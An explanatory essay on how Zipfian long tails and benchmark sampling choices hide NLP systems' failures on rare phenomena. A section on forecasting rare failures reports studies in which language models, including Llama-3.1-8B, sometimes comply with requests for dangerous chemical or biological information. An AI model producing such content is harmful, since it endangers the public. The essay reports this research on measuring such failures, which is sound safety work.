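# Why NLP benchmarks under-sample rare language phenomena, and how this inflates measured generalisation

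## What is a rare phenomenon, and why is language full of them?

Language contains an enormous number of rare phenomena: words, meanings, constructions and names that are each uncommon but together common. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, search, question answering and text generation. NLP researchers mostly compare their systems by running them on shared test sets. They treat a high score on a respected test set as evidence that a system can handle language of that kind, and often it can. But test sets contain few of the rare phenomena, and a system can fail on many of them with hardly any effect on its score.

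A search program that only matches words reduces the question "What do frogs eat?" to "frog" and "eat", then looks for sentences that contain both. Katz and Lin (2003), in *Selectively Using Relations to Improve Precision in Question Answering*, ran such a program over an encyclopedia of about 20,000 articles. It returned 32 sentences, only one of which gave the diet of frogs. Others were about alligators, bats, bowfins and kookaburras, which eat frogs. The program could not distinguish the question from "What eats frogs?", because the two have the same content words and differ only in who does the eating. Katz and Lin also built a program that matched grammatical relations (frog as eater, something unknown as eaten), and it returned only the correct sentence.

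Most questions don't have this problem. "What do children read?" has no sensible reversal, since nothing reads children, so ignoring grammar does no harm there. The problem arises with verbs such as eat, defeat, visit, meet and love, whose subject and object can change places and still make sense. Katz and Lin hand-picked 16 questions that contained either this problem or a related one, where an adjective such as "largest" could belong to more than one noun. On those questions, an average of 29% of the word-matcher's sentences were correct, against 84% for the relation-matcher. Yet Katz and Lin conceded at the start of their paper that systems built around elaborate grammatical analysis generally did worse overall than systems with none.

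### Some terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A system learns from *training data*, and researchers score it on separate *test data* that it should not have seen. Very often they create both by dividing one collection at random. This *random split* gives the two parts the same distribution, so whatever is rare in the training data is about equally rare in the test data. Researchers usually report an *aggregate score*, a single number averaged over all the test items.

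A *phenomenon* here is any recurring feature of language that a system must handle, such as a word, one sense of a word ("bank" as the side of a river), a construction, or a name. An aggregate score weights each phenomenon by its frequency in the test set.

A benchmark score is supposed to represent performance on a *target population*, a body of language use such as all the questions that users will ever type into an encyclopedia's search box. People also want to know about *generalisation*, meaning correct performance on inputs that differ from those in training. A benchmark has a *coverage gap* if it lacks some phenomenon or contains it less often than the target population does. A *challenge set* consists of items that somebody chose or wrote to contain a particular phenomenon, whatever its natural frequency. Katz and Lin's 16 questions are a small challenge set. Their paper also contrasts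 "The bird ate the snake" with "The snake ate the bird". These sentences form a *minimal pair*: they differ in one respect and so test whether a system reacts to that difference.

A rare phenomenon is one that makes up a small share of the target population. There is no natural cut-off, and the same word can be rare or common depending on the *genre*, a kind of text with its own purpose and conventions, such as news, fiction or medical notes. For example, "stenosis" is rare in general English but common in cardiology. Sample size matters too, because something that occurs once in 10,000 sentences will probably be missing from a test set of 500 but will appear about a hundred times in a test set of a million.

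### Zipf's law, with a worked example

Words are the easiest phenomenon to count. Linguists distinguish *types*, the distinct words, from *tokens*, their occurrences: "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types. Rank the types of a large text from the commonest downwards, and the frequency f of the word at rank r comes out at roughly

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^s

with s close to 1. This is Zipf's law, after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who never claimed to have found it first. With s = 1, the second word occurs half as often as the first and the third word a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up almost 7% of tokens, "of" about 3.6% and "and" about 2.9%. So the prediction is very good for "of" and somewhat low for "and".

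In a hypothetical language with exactly 100,000 word types and s = 1, the probability of each word is its proportion divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000, which is about 12.09. The most common word has a probability of 1/12.09, or 8%. The first 100 terms of the sum add up to 5.19, so the 100 most common words cover 43% of all tokens. The first 10,000 terms add up to 9.79, so the 10,000 most common words cover 81%. The other 90,000 types share the remaining 19%, and each occurs less than once in 120,000 tokens on average. The few very frequent types are the *head* of the distribution and the many infrequent ones are its *tail*.

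If the 20 words of a sentence are drawn independently, and each has a 0.81 chance of being among the 10,000 most common types, the chance that all 20 are is 0.81^20, or about 1.5%. About 98.5% of such sentences therefore contain at least one rare word from beyond rank 10,000.

A test set can have a rare word in almost every sentence and still leave most rare words untested. For example, a test set of 1,000 of these sentences contains 20,000 tokens. About 3,800 of those tokens will come from beyond rank 10,000, but they belong to about 3,700 different types, nearly all of which occur once. The other 86,000 types beyond that rank, about 96% of the rare words, do not occur at all.

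### Vocabulary never runs out

The imaginary language had a closed list of words. Real ones keep producing more. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, counted words in six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each with between 1.8 and 2.6 billion tokens. The number of types V grew with the number of tokens L according to Heaps's law,

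V = αL^β

where α and β are constants that depend on the collection. They found β between 0.53 and 0.61. With exponents like these, doubling the amount of text adds 44% to 53% to the vocabulary, and it goes on doing so after a billion words.

Many of these types occur exactly once in the whole collection. Linguists call them *hapax legomena*, and a simple argument makes them very informative. Take one token out of a text and check whether its type occurs anywhere in what remains. It fails to occur there precisely when the token was a hapax. So if N is the number of tokens and N₁ the number of types that occur once, the share of tokens that would have been new, given all the others, is N₁/N. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the *next* token will be a type nobody has yet seen in the sample:

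P(next token is a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

Applied to the counts that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues give, it yields the last column below.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Types (millions) | Share of types seen once | Chance that the next token is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English books | 2.62 | 3.1 | 42% | 1 in 2,000 |
| English tweets | 1.80 | 2.8 | 50% | 1 in 1,260 |
| Spanish web pages | 1.89 | 3.7 | 51% | 1 in 990 |
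| Spanish tweets | 1.80 | 4.3 | 59% | 1 in 710 |
| Turkish web pages | 2.64 | 9.8 | 53% | 1 in 510 |
| Turkish tweets | 1.80 | 13.3 | 62% | 1 in 220 |

After 2.6 billion words of English books, a reader would still meet a word they had not seen before every six or seven pages. Such words are far more common in Turkish because it builds words by adding several suffixes to a stem, so a single word can express what takes a phrase in English.

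These figures call for some caution. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues count any string between spaces or punctuation marks as a word, so the new types include misspellings, names and stray variants as well as dictionary words. A system in use has to cope with misspellings too, so it isn't obvious that they should be excluded. The estimate also assumes that the next token comes from the same mix of sources as the rest. Somebody who moves from the English books to medical notes will meet new words much more often than once in 2,000.

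Heaps's law and the Good-Turing estimate both describe the rate at which new types appear. Under Heaps's law this rate is the slope of the curve, βV/L, and the Good-Turing estimate of it is N₁/N. L and N both stand for the number of tokens, so if the two rates are equal, the share of types seen once, N₁/V, should be close to β. The match is loose, with shares from 42% to 62% and exponents from 0.53 to 0.61, and the English books fit least well.

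### Productive grammar

New combinations of words are more common than new words because of how grammar works. From a finite experience of language, a speaker can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Linguists call this *productivity*. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs give a billion combinations of subject, verb and object. If only one in a hundred makes sense, that still leaves ten million possible sentences, before adding any adjectives or relative clauses. Each has a small chance of being the next thing someone says, and no sample contains them all.

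In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) formalise this using P_N, the probability that the next event is new after N events. For a productive process, P_N stays above zero at every sample size that occurs in practice. Statisticians call the range of N where P_N is above zero the LNRE ("large number of rare events") zone. LeBrun and colleagues think the zone for natural language probably extends many orders of magnitude beyond all the text available for training language models. They checked a small part of this zone by applying the Good-Turing estimate to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more words, the chance that the next sequence was new remained substantial after more than ten million samples.

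Rare sequences matter for testing mainly because systems may handle them worse than common ones. This is hard to check, at least for language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to sequences of words, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. Most people would agree that a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke is likelier than "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized", though probably neither had occurred before LeBrun and colleagues wrote them down. But no one can say how much likelier it is. Researchers fall back on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text on average. The averaging is a problem because a low perplexity reflects some degree of fit to the language but doesn't show in detail which features of the language the model has learned, as Meister and Cotterell (2021) point out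 in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*.

LeBrun and colleagues got around this by making a language whose probabilities they did know. They trained GPT-2-medium, a language model design that OpenAI published in 2019, on 1.5 million sentences of web text, and then treated whatever that model generated as the language to learn. For any sentence in it they could compute the exact probability. They next trained fresh models on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence x they calculated

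error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_M is the probability that the new model gave and p_L is the true one. A negative error means that the model thought the sentence less likely than it really was.

After about five passes over its training data, GPT-2-medium estimated the probabilities of the sentences in it almost perfectly, whether they were rare or common. All the models gave most new sentences too little probability, with larger shortfalls for rarer sentences. Training on more data reduced the shortfall, but even with 30 million sentences it levelled off above zero. The missing probability did not go to common sentences, and the model gave too much to garbled ones. The researchers made these by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words in test sentences, up to 30 times over.

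The size of this shortfall is no guide to what a current model would show on real language, because LeBrun and colleagues' models were small even for 2022 and their artificial language, as they acknowledge, probably has less structure than a natural one. The direction of the effect is more believable. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) found that language models predict a sequence of words in natural text better the more often it occurs in their training data. They also compared human text with text that models wrote and found that, among sequences longer than four tokens, a larger share of those in the human text were absent from the training data.

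The experiment's lesson about measurement doesn't depend on model size. LeBrun and colleagues could see the pattern only because they had the true probability of each sentence to compare against. A single average over the test sentences would have hidden it.

### How good is the fit?

The worked example assumed that Zipf's law with s = 1 holds at every rank, but real word counts fit it less neatly. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, argues that the usual way of drawing the curve makes it look tidier than it is, because researchers take a word's rank and its frequency from the same text. Suppose all words were equally common. Some would still turn up more often than others in any given sample by chance, so sorting them by count would produce a falling curve. Piantadosi instead divides the tokens of a text at random into two halves and takes the rank from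 one and the frequency from the other. When he did this for a large collection of American English, Benoit Mandelbrot's adjusted version of the law, f(r) ∝ 1/(r + b)^s with b near 2.7, still accounted for nearly all the variation. But the remaining errors were not random, and he describes language as "only near-Zipfian". The errors showed a sag among the rare words and a series of wiggles among the common ones.

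Other studies also find that Zipf's law breaks down in this region. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* (Williams, Lessard and colleagues, 2014) reports that for single words the law holds for at most three to four orders of magnitude before a clear break. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues see the curve steepen between ranks 10,000 and 100,000, and they attribute the steeper part to new coinages, technical terms, spelling variants and typing errors. Meister and Cotterell fitted the plain law to the 10,000 most common words in a million samples from Wikipedia. They compared the share of the text covered by all words down to a given rank, and at the worst point the fitted curve differed from the actual text by about 15 percentage points. A close fit to the law is evidently no sign of good language, since the best fit in their study came from a crude model that predicts each word from the two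 before it, and that model wrote the worst text.

The worked example's exact percentages are wrong for any real language, but its conclusion holds. If the curve steepens from s = 1 to s = 1.8 at rank 10,000 and then continues without end, the types beyond that rank cover 11% of tokens instead of 19%, and about nine in ten 20-word sentences still contain at least one of them. A tail that steep corresponds to a Heaps exponent of about 0.55, which is within the range that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues measured.

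The assumption that words occur independently is weaker. In Piantadosi's example, "Dallas" is more likely to occur in a conversation about Lyndon Johnson than in one about Carl Sagan. A word's overall frequency is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each context is. A word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens of medical notes and nowhere else has an overall frequency of one in a million if medical notes make up 1% of the population. Rare words therefore cluster, and fewer sentences contain a given rare word than if words were drawn independently. This matters for benchmarks because leaving out one genre removes all the words that occur only in that genre.

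### Beyond single words

Similar frequency curves appear well outside ordinary vocabulary, though the evidence is uneven. It is decent for names. Piantadosi finds that the names of planets and chemical elements closely fit such a curve, in domains where nature largely determines what there is to name. He also asked 25 people to each write a story of at least 2,000 words about eight creatures with invented names, such as Wug, Plit and Blicket. The instructions did not make any creature more important than another, but the writers still used a few names often and the others little, in approximately Zipfian proportions. He warns that averaging over writers may have helped to create this pattern.

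For meanings, Piantadosi uses lists of basic concepts, such as "mother", in 17 languages. Their frequencies fall off along similar curves in every language, and a concept that is common in one tends to be common in the others. This is evidence about concepts and doesn't directly show how a word's occurrences are divided among its senses. For grammar, he uses counts of parts of speech, which follow the curve perhaps even better than words do, except among the rarest categories. In 2014 he was unsure whether the curve also holds for sequences of words, while Williams and colleagues maintain that phrases are exactly where it does hold.

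Researchers who study constructions more often cite Zipf's law than fit it to data. *The Lost Combinator* (Steedman, 2018) looks back on decades in which computational linguists found that the refinements linguists cared about barely improved overall results over much simpler methods. Steedman attributes this to Zipf's law, because the sentences that the simple methods get wrong are "off in the long tail". *Grammar Acquisition by Child and Machine* (Steedman, Baldridge and colleagues, 2005) had already made the same prediction about one family of constructions. This explanation isn't based on curve-fitting, but it explains Katz and Lin's experience rather well, since a program that can tell eater from eaten gains a lot on a few questions and nothing on the rest.

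Researchers still disagree about why the curves take this shape. Part of the answer must be what people need to talk about. "Happy" is more common than "disillusioned" because people talk about happiness more often. But people had no prior need to talk about the invented creatures, and Piantadosi gets a roughly Zipfian curve even when he splits English text into pseudo-words at every letter "e". Many different mechanisms produce the curve, so producing it is weak evidence for any one of them. The case against taking benchmark scores at face value requires only that a long tail makes up a good share of the language, which nobody in this dispute denies.

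Given such a tail, a benchmark can make a system look better than it is in three ways, which discussions of benchmarks often conflate. The test set can represent the target population accurately but be too small to show failures on phenomena that are each rare. It can contain a smaller share of rare cases than real use does, so that its score gives too little weight to whatever the system does badly. Or its items can resemble the training data so closely that the system gets them right with little generalisation.

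## How can a system fail on rare phenomena and still score well?

An aggregate score is a weighted average in which rare phenomena have small weights. Suppose that each item in a benchmark belongs to exactly one phenomenon k. (Real sentences contain many phenomena at once, but the simplification does no harm here.) If b_k is the share of benchmark items that belong to k, and a_k is the system's accuracy on them, then

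benchmark score = Σ b_k a_k

In the target population the same phenomenon has some other share, t_k, so users get an accuracy of Σ t_k a_k. The difference between the two is

gap = Σ (b_k − t_k) a_k

Suppose the tail makes up 20% of use but only 5% of the benchmark, and a system gets 95% of head items and 60% of tail items right. The benchmark score is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%, while accuracy in real use is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%. With only two groups, the gap is the tail's share of use minus its share of the benchmark, multiplied by the difference in accuracy, which gives 0.15 × 35 = 5.25 points. A coverage gap therefore leaves the score unchanged if the system does equally well on both groups, and lowers it if the under-sampled items are the easier ones.

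The five-point gap means that the error rate nearly doubles, from 6.75% on the benchmark to 12% in real use. The tail accounts for 30% of the errors on the benchmark and two thirds of those in use, so developers who use benchmark errors to decide what to fix will mostly see head errors. Raising tail accuracy from 60% to 80% would add 1 point to the benchmark score, about as much as raising head accuracy from 95% to 96%. In real use, the tail improvement would add 4 points and the head improvement 0.8.

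The formula assumes that accuracy on a given phenomenon is the same in both places. It may not be, since the benchmark's examples of a construction could be shorter or cleaner than the ones users write, or closer to the training data. If a_k^B and a_k^T are the accuracies on the benchmark and in the target population, the gap has two parts:

gap = Σ (b_k − t_k) a_k^B + Σ t_k (a_k^B − a_k^T)

The first sum measures the effect of a different mix of phenomena, and the second measures the effect of different accuracy on the same phenomena. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split for prediction in general. Its example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in training and 61% in Maryland. The split works only for inputs that occur in both distributions. If a phenomenon is missing from the benchmark, there is no measured value of a_k^B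 for it.

Changing the mix of questions in real benchmarks does move scores, usually by a few points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports an experiment on 15 open-weight models, in which researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 questions from a pool of existing benchmarks. Two of their four sampling methods copied the subject mix of well-known tests. A model's average English score differed by 3.4 points between the most and least favourable mix, and many models changed rank. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), however, reweighting didn't change the ranking of 15 models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. The best model scored 79.7% with equal weight for each subject, 79.6% with equal weight for each question and 77.6% with extra weight on science and technology. Both experiments reweight broad subjects, so they show that weighting matters in practice but not how large the gap is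 for rare phenomena.

### What a faithful sample misses

Now suppose there is no coverage gap, because the benchmark's makers drew their items at random from real use. The score is then unbiased, which means that over many such samples it would average 88%. But it has poor resolution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score s is then an estimate, and if each answer is either right or wrong it has a standard error of

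SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where n is the number of questions. With s = 88% and n = 1,000 this is about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval extends 2 points either side.

If a phenomenon occurs in 0.2% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 will contain two examples on average and has a 13.5% chance (0.998^1000) of containing none. A system that fails on every instance loses 0.2 points, a fifth of the standard error. To measure accuracy on the phenomenon itself to within 10 points, testers need about 96 examples (from the same formula, with s at its worst case of 50%). They would have to draw about 48,000 random items to get that many, unless they deliberately collected extra examples.

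| Share of inputs | Expected examples in 1,000 items | Chance of no examples | Random items needed to measure accuracy to within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 9,600 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 13.5% | 48,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | 192,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 960,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that items are independent, and rare words tend to cluster. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Similarly, ten examples of a technical term from one document may provide little more information than one.

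A representative sample of 1,000 items would still contain about 200 from the tail, so anyone who labelled them could see that the system did poorly on the tail as a whole. But the aggregate score would not show how it did on individual phenomena. If the tail consists of 100 phenomena with a share of 0.2% each, the score is 88% whether the system gets 60% on all of them or fails completely on 40 and handles the other 60 perfectly.

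Sometimes testers see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 items without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, a drug may still have a side effect that no one has seen, and the same bound applies within subgroups such as an age group. If the test set has only two examples of a phenomenon and the system gets both right, the approximation is too crude, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, so the system could still be failing on three quarters of all such inputs.

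The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The limit applies only to the population the sample came from.

### Ties

Small samples also make it hard to compare systems, which is what researchers mostly use benchmarks for. Suppose two systems give identical answers except on the 0.2% phenomenon, which one always gets right and the other always gets wrong. Miller recommends comparing systems question by question, since this cancels out the luck of drawing easy or hard questions. But the systems must still differ on at least six questions, all in the same direction, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard sign test. A sample of 1,000 questions will contain six or more examples of the phenomenon less than 2% of the time.

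Real systems also disagree about other items, which adds noise. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and the order of the training examples, but any two of them gave different answers to about 7% of the items in the standard test. With 1,000 items, this can produce a standard error of 0.8 points on the difference between two scores, which is four times the 0.2 points a system would lose by failing every item with the rare phenomenon.

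All 100 copies of BERT scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues also gave them a challenge set that included swaps of subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have given 50%. Katz and Lin's word-matcher missed the same distinction in the frog example. BERT is very old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models handle swaps. But the effect on the overall score doesn't depend on the model. If swaps made up 0.2% of a test, raising accuracy on them from 0% to 66.2% would add only 0.13 points.

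Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares pairs of models whose overall scores in English were within 5 points of each other. The models in a pair typically differed by 4.7 points within a given subject, but their strengths and weaknesses largely cancelled out, so the median difference in overall score was only 1.24 points.

Many test sets are too small to reliably detect even larger differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examines the statistical power of NLP experiments, which is the chance that an experiment detects a real difference. The paper concludes that for several tasks in GLUE, then a popular collection of English tests, most attempted comparisons with the best models would have too little power.

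### Averaging by phenomenon

An obvious response is to change the weights. An average over items (a *micro-average*) weights each phenomenon by its frequency, while an average over phenomena (a *macro-average*) weights them all equally. Suppose the head in the earlier example consists of 10 phenomena that each make up 8% of use, and the tail consists of 100 phenomena that each make up 0.2%. The micro-average over real use is 88%, while the macro-average is (10 × 95% + 100 × 60%)/110, or 63%.

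Weightings in between are also possible. To measure how well language technology serves the world, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, gave a language with n speakers a weight proportional to n^τ. Setting τ = 1 counts every speaker equally, and τ = 0 counts each of about 6,500 languages equally. In the example above, applying τ = 0.5 to shares of use gives a score of 74%. Blasi and colleagues found that τ = 1 makes Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish the priorities for improvement, while values near 0 favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

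*Macro-Average* (Gowda, Lignos and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine translation measure that gives every word type equal weight. The usual measure, BLEU, compares a system's translation with a human one and gives each word token equal weight, so it depends heavily on common words like "if" and "and". The macro-average instead gives each word type a score, based on how often the system used the word where the human translation did, and averages those scores. The paper compared systems trained on translated text with systems trained without any. From French to English, the two kinds nearly tied on BLEU, at 31.1 and 31.2, but the system trained on translated text led on the macro-average by 41.6 to 33.6. It also led on the macro-average in the other five translation directions tested, though by only half a point from English to German.

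They also tested how well each measure predicted the quality of a search in which people use machine translation to find foreign documents in their own language. The macro-average was the best predictor in five of six settings built from Lithuanian, Pashto and Bulgarian documents, but it was no better than the other measures on a second search task with Czech and German. It was also a poor guide to fluency. So giving rare words more weight helps when the purpose depends on content words, but it doesn't produce a better measure in general.

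Equal weighting also makes the score noisy, because most of the weight goes to the phenomena with the fewest examples. And it makes the score depend on how the phenomena are divided, since splitting one construction into ten subtypes multiplies its weight by ten.

### Should rare things count for little?

The case for weighting by frequency is strong. If all errors are equally serious, the frequency-weighted score on the target population gives the expected number of errors, and any other weighting will sometimes rank a system with more errors above one with fewer. Over a million uses of the system in the example, raising accuracy on one tail phenomenon from 60% to 100% fixes 800 errors, and so does raising head accuracy from 95% to 95.1%. If the second is easier, developers should do that. Frequency weights also don't depend on how anyone divides language into phenomena, because the shares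 of a construction's subtypes add up to the share of the whole. Across languages, weighting by number of speakers counts each person equally, which is why *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) adopts it in a study of Indian languages. The linguistic refinements in Steedman's complaint barely improved results, so the field may have been right to ignore them.

People who want more attention to rare constructions still accept that frequency matters. Rimell and Yuret (2010) complain in *Next Generation Parser Evaluation* that overall scores for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, give too much weight to easy and frequent things such as determiners. In the same sentence, they call frequency weighting "obviously important".

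The argument for frequency weighting supports weighting by t_k, the shares in the target population. It doesn't justify a benchmark whose shares b_k are different. If the tail makes up 20% of use but only 5% of the test, the benchmark under-weights it even by the standard of frequency weighting.

Weighting phenomena by frequency also doesn't justify neglecting the tail as a whole. Each of the 100 tail phenomena accounts for less than 1% of the system's errors in use, so a developer could reasonably decline to work on any one of them, but together they account for two thirds of those errors.

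The assumption that every error costs the same is much weaker. If an error on phenomenon k has cost c_k, the quantity to minimise is

expected cost = Σ t_k (1 − a_k) c_k

and a phenomenon with a share of 0.2% matters as much as one with a share of 20% if its errors are 100 times as costly. Mistaking the name of a drug in a medical note could easily be 100 times worse than dropping an article. But rare phenomena aren't always costly, and somebody has to estimate the costs. This is an argument for weighting by frequency and cost together, and gives no support to equal weights.

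Averages over all users also hide differences between users. A phenomenon that makes up 20% of what 1% of users write can make up only 0.2% of the text overall. If a system always fails on it, accuracy for those users falls by 20 percentage points. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) calls high overall accuracy with low accuracy for a minority "representation disparity", and gives the example of speech recognisers that do badly on minority accents. The disparity can grow because users whom a system serves badly may stop using it, and developers who retrain it on the remaining users' data will then have even fewer examples from that group. The phenomenon then becomes rarer in the data partly because the system failed on it, so its frequency is a poor measure of how much people need it.

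Volume of use also matters for failures that no number of correct answers can make up for, such as dangerous instructions. People want to know whether such a failure will happen at all, and an average score doesn't show that. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If users send a billion queries a day, a phenomenon found in 0.2% of them comes up two million times a day. For other kinds of failure, volume alone is a weak argument for concern, because the number of correct answers grows in the same proportion.

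### Forecasting failures too rare for the test set

Most work on predicting such failures comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about harmful outputs that no test has yet produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same query properly 999 times and badly once. Each query therefore has a probability p of failure, but an ordinary test records only a pass or a fail. Some of the queries a model passes can have a much higher p than others.

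Jones and colleagues estimate p for every query in a small test set and look at the highest values. They transform each one into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that far enough into the tail, the share of queries whose score exceeds ψ falls off exponentially. If ψ is now the score that only one query in n exceeds, this means

log(1/n) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n. In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The worst in 10,000 should then have an exponent of 2.67, or one failure in about 460 attempts, and the worst in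 100,000 one in about 60.

They tested this on four of Anthropic's models, with queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. For most tests they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for p, because calculating it takes little compute. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the test set alone would have given no estimate. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and the prediction was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

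A model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so a fixed answer is a crude proxy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it fails more often, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights correct for the alteration, and the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and save effort by moving samples towards partial answers that look likelier to end in the rare event.

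Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

These methods should also work for ordinary errors if a program can recognise a wrong answer. But they forecast how bad the worst query will be without identifying the word or construction that causes the failure. They also need test queries from the same distribution as real use, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two differ. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ordinary ways, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. If the test set leaves out the phrasings that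 cause failures, the ten highest scores will come from other queries, and the line fitted to them will forecast failures for a different population of queries from the one in real use.

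## Do benchmarks contain fewer rare cases than the language they stand for?

The mix of items in a benchmark distorts its score only if the shares b_k differ from the shares t_k in the target population. Nobody knows t_k for most rare phenomena, so the best direct comparisons concern features common enough to count. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted negations such as "never", "impossible" and "careless" in eight English datasets. In online reviews, conversations and books, between 22.6% and 29.9% of sentences contain a negation. The figure was between 0.8% and 16.0% in seven of the datasets and 26.2% in the eighth, which has only 804 sentences. Short sentences have less room for a negation, which may explain part of the difference. But there is also a difference among questions, where 15.8% to 20.2% of those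 in general English contain a negation, compared with 8.1% of those in QQP, a dataset of questions from the website Quora.

An item can also contain a phenomenon without testing it. Hossain and colleagues called a negation important if removing it would change the right answer. In QNLI, where systems decide whether a text answers a question, 97.7% of negations were unimportant, so only about 20 of the 852 validation items with a negation required a system to understand it. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 0.92 on the items with unimportant negations and 0.67 on those with important ones. Twenty items give a very rough estimate, but RoBERTa scored lower on important negations in all five datasets that had both kinds. It scored 0.91 on all QNLI items with negation and 0.93 on those without, so the usual comparison between these two groups would have barely shown the problem.

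Datasets made specially for negation also under-sample its rarer expressions. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) lists 214 English expressions of negation, including "with the exception of", and reports that existing negation datasets often rely on a few very frequent ones.

### Convenient sources and popular topics

Gaps like these can arise at several stages of making a benchmark, starting with the choice of text. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of possible items, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets.

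A random sample leaves out whatever is missing from the list it is drawn from. For SQuAD, a very influential set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) picked 536 articles at random from the top 10,000 by PageRank, which ranks a page highly if many highly ranked pages link to it. English Wikipedia had about five million articles at the time, so 99.8% of them had no chance of selection. The researchers also discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. *DRCD* (2018) used the same cut-off of 10,000 articles for a Chinese dataset. *PQuAD* (2022) took 1,125 highly ranked Persian articles from 600,000 that had an information box. Articles on obscure subjects, such as a little-known village or beetle, are unlikely to pass this filter in any of the three languages.

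Real questions from users seem like an obvious remedy. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, used queries that people had typed into Google, but only those of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period. If a query has an expected count of λ in that period, and users search independently, the chance that at least two of them issue it is

P(at least 2) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

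The probability of passing is 26% for λ = 1, 0.47% for λ = 0.1 and 0.005% for λ = 0.01. Among rare queries, a query ten times rarer is therefore about a hundred times less likely to pass. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also required a Wikipedia page among the top five search results, and their filters rejected most questions beginning with "how to".

An unusual query may still consist of ordinary words and grammar, so these rules remove rare topics and names more reliably than rare constructions. The eight-word minimum may even increase the share of rare constructions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose longer queries because they are more complex, and complex queries probably contain more unusual grammar than "weather paris" does. A benchmark can therefore under-sample rare topics and names while over-sampling rare constructions.

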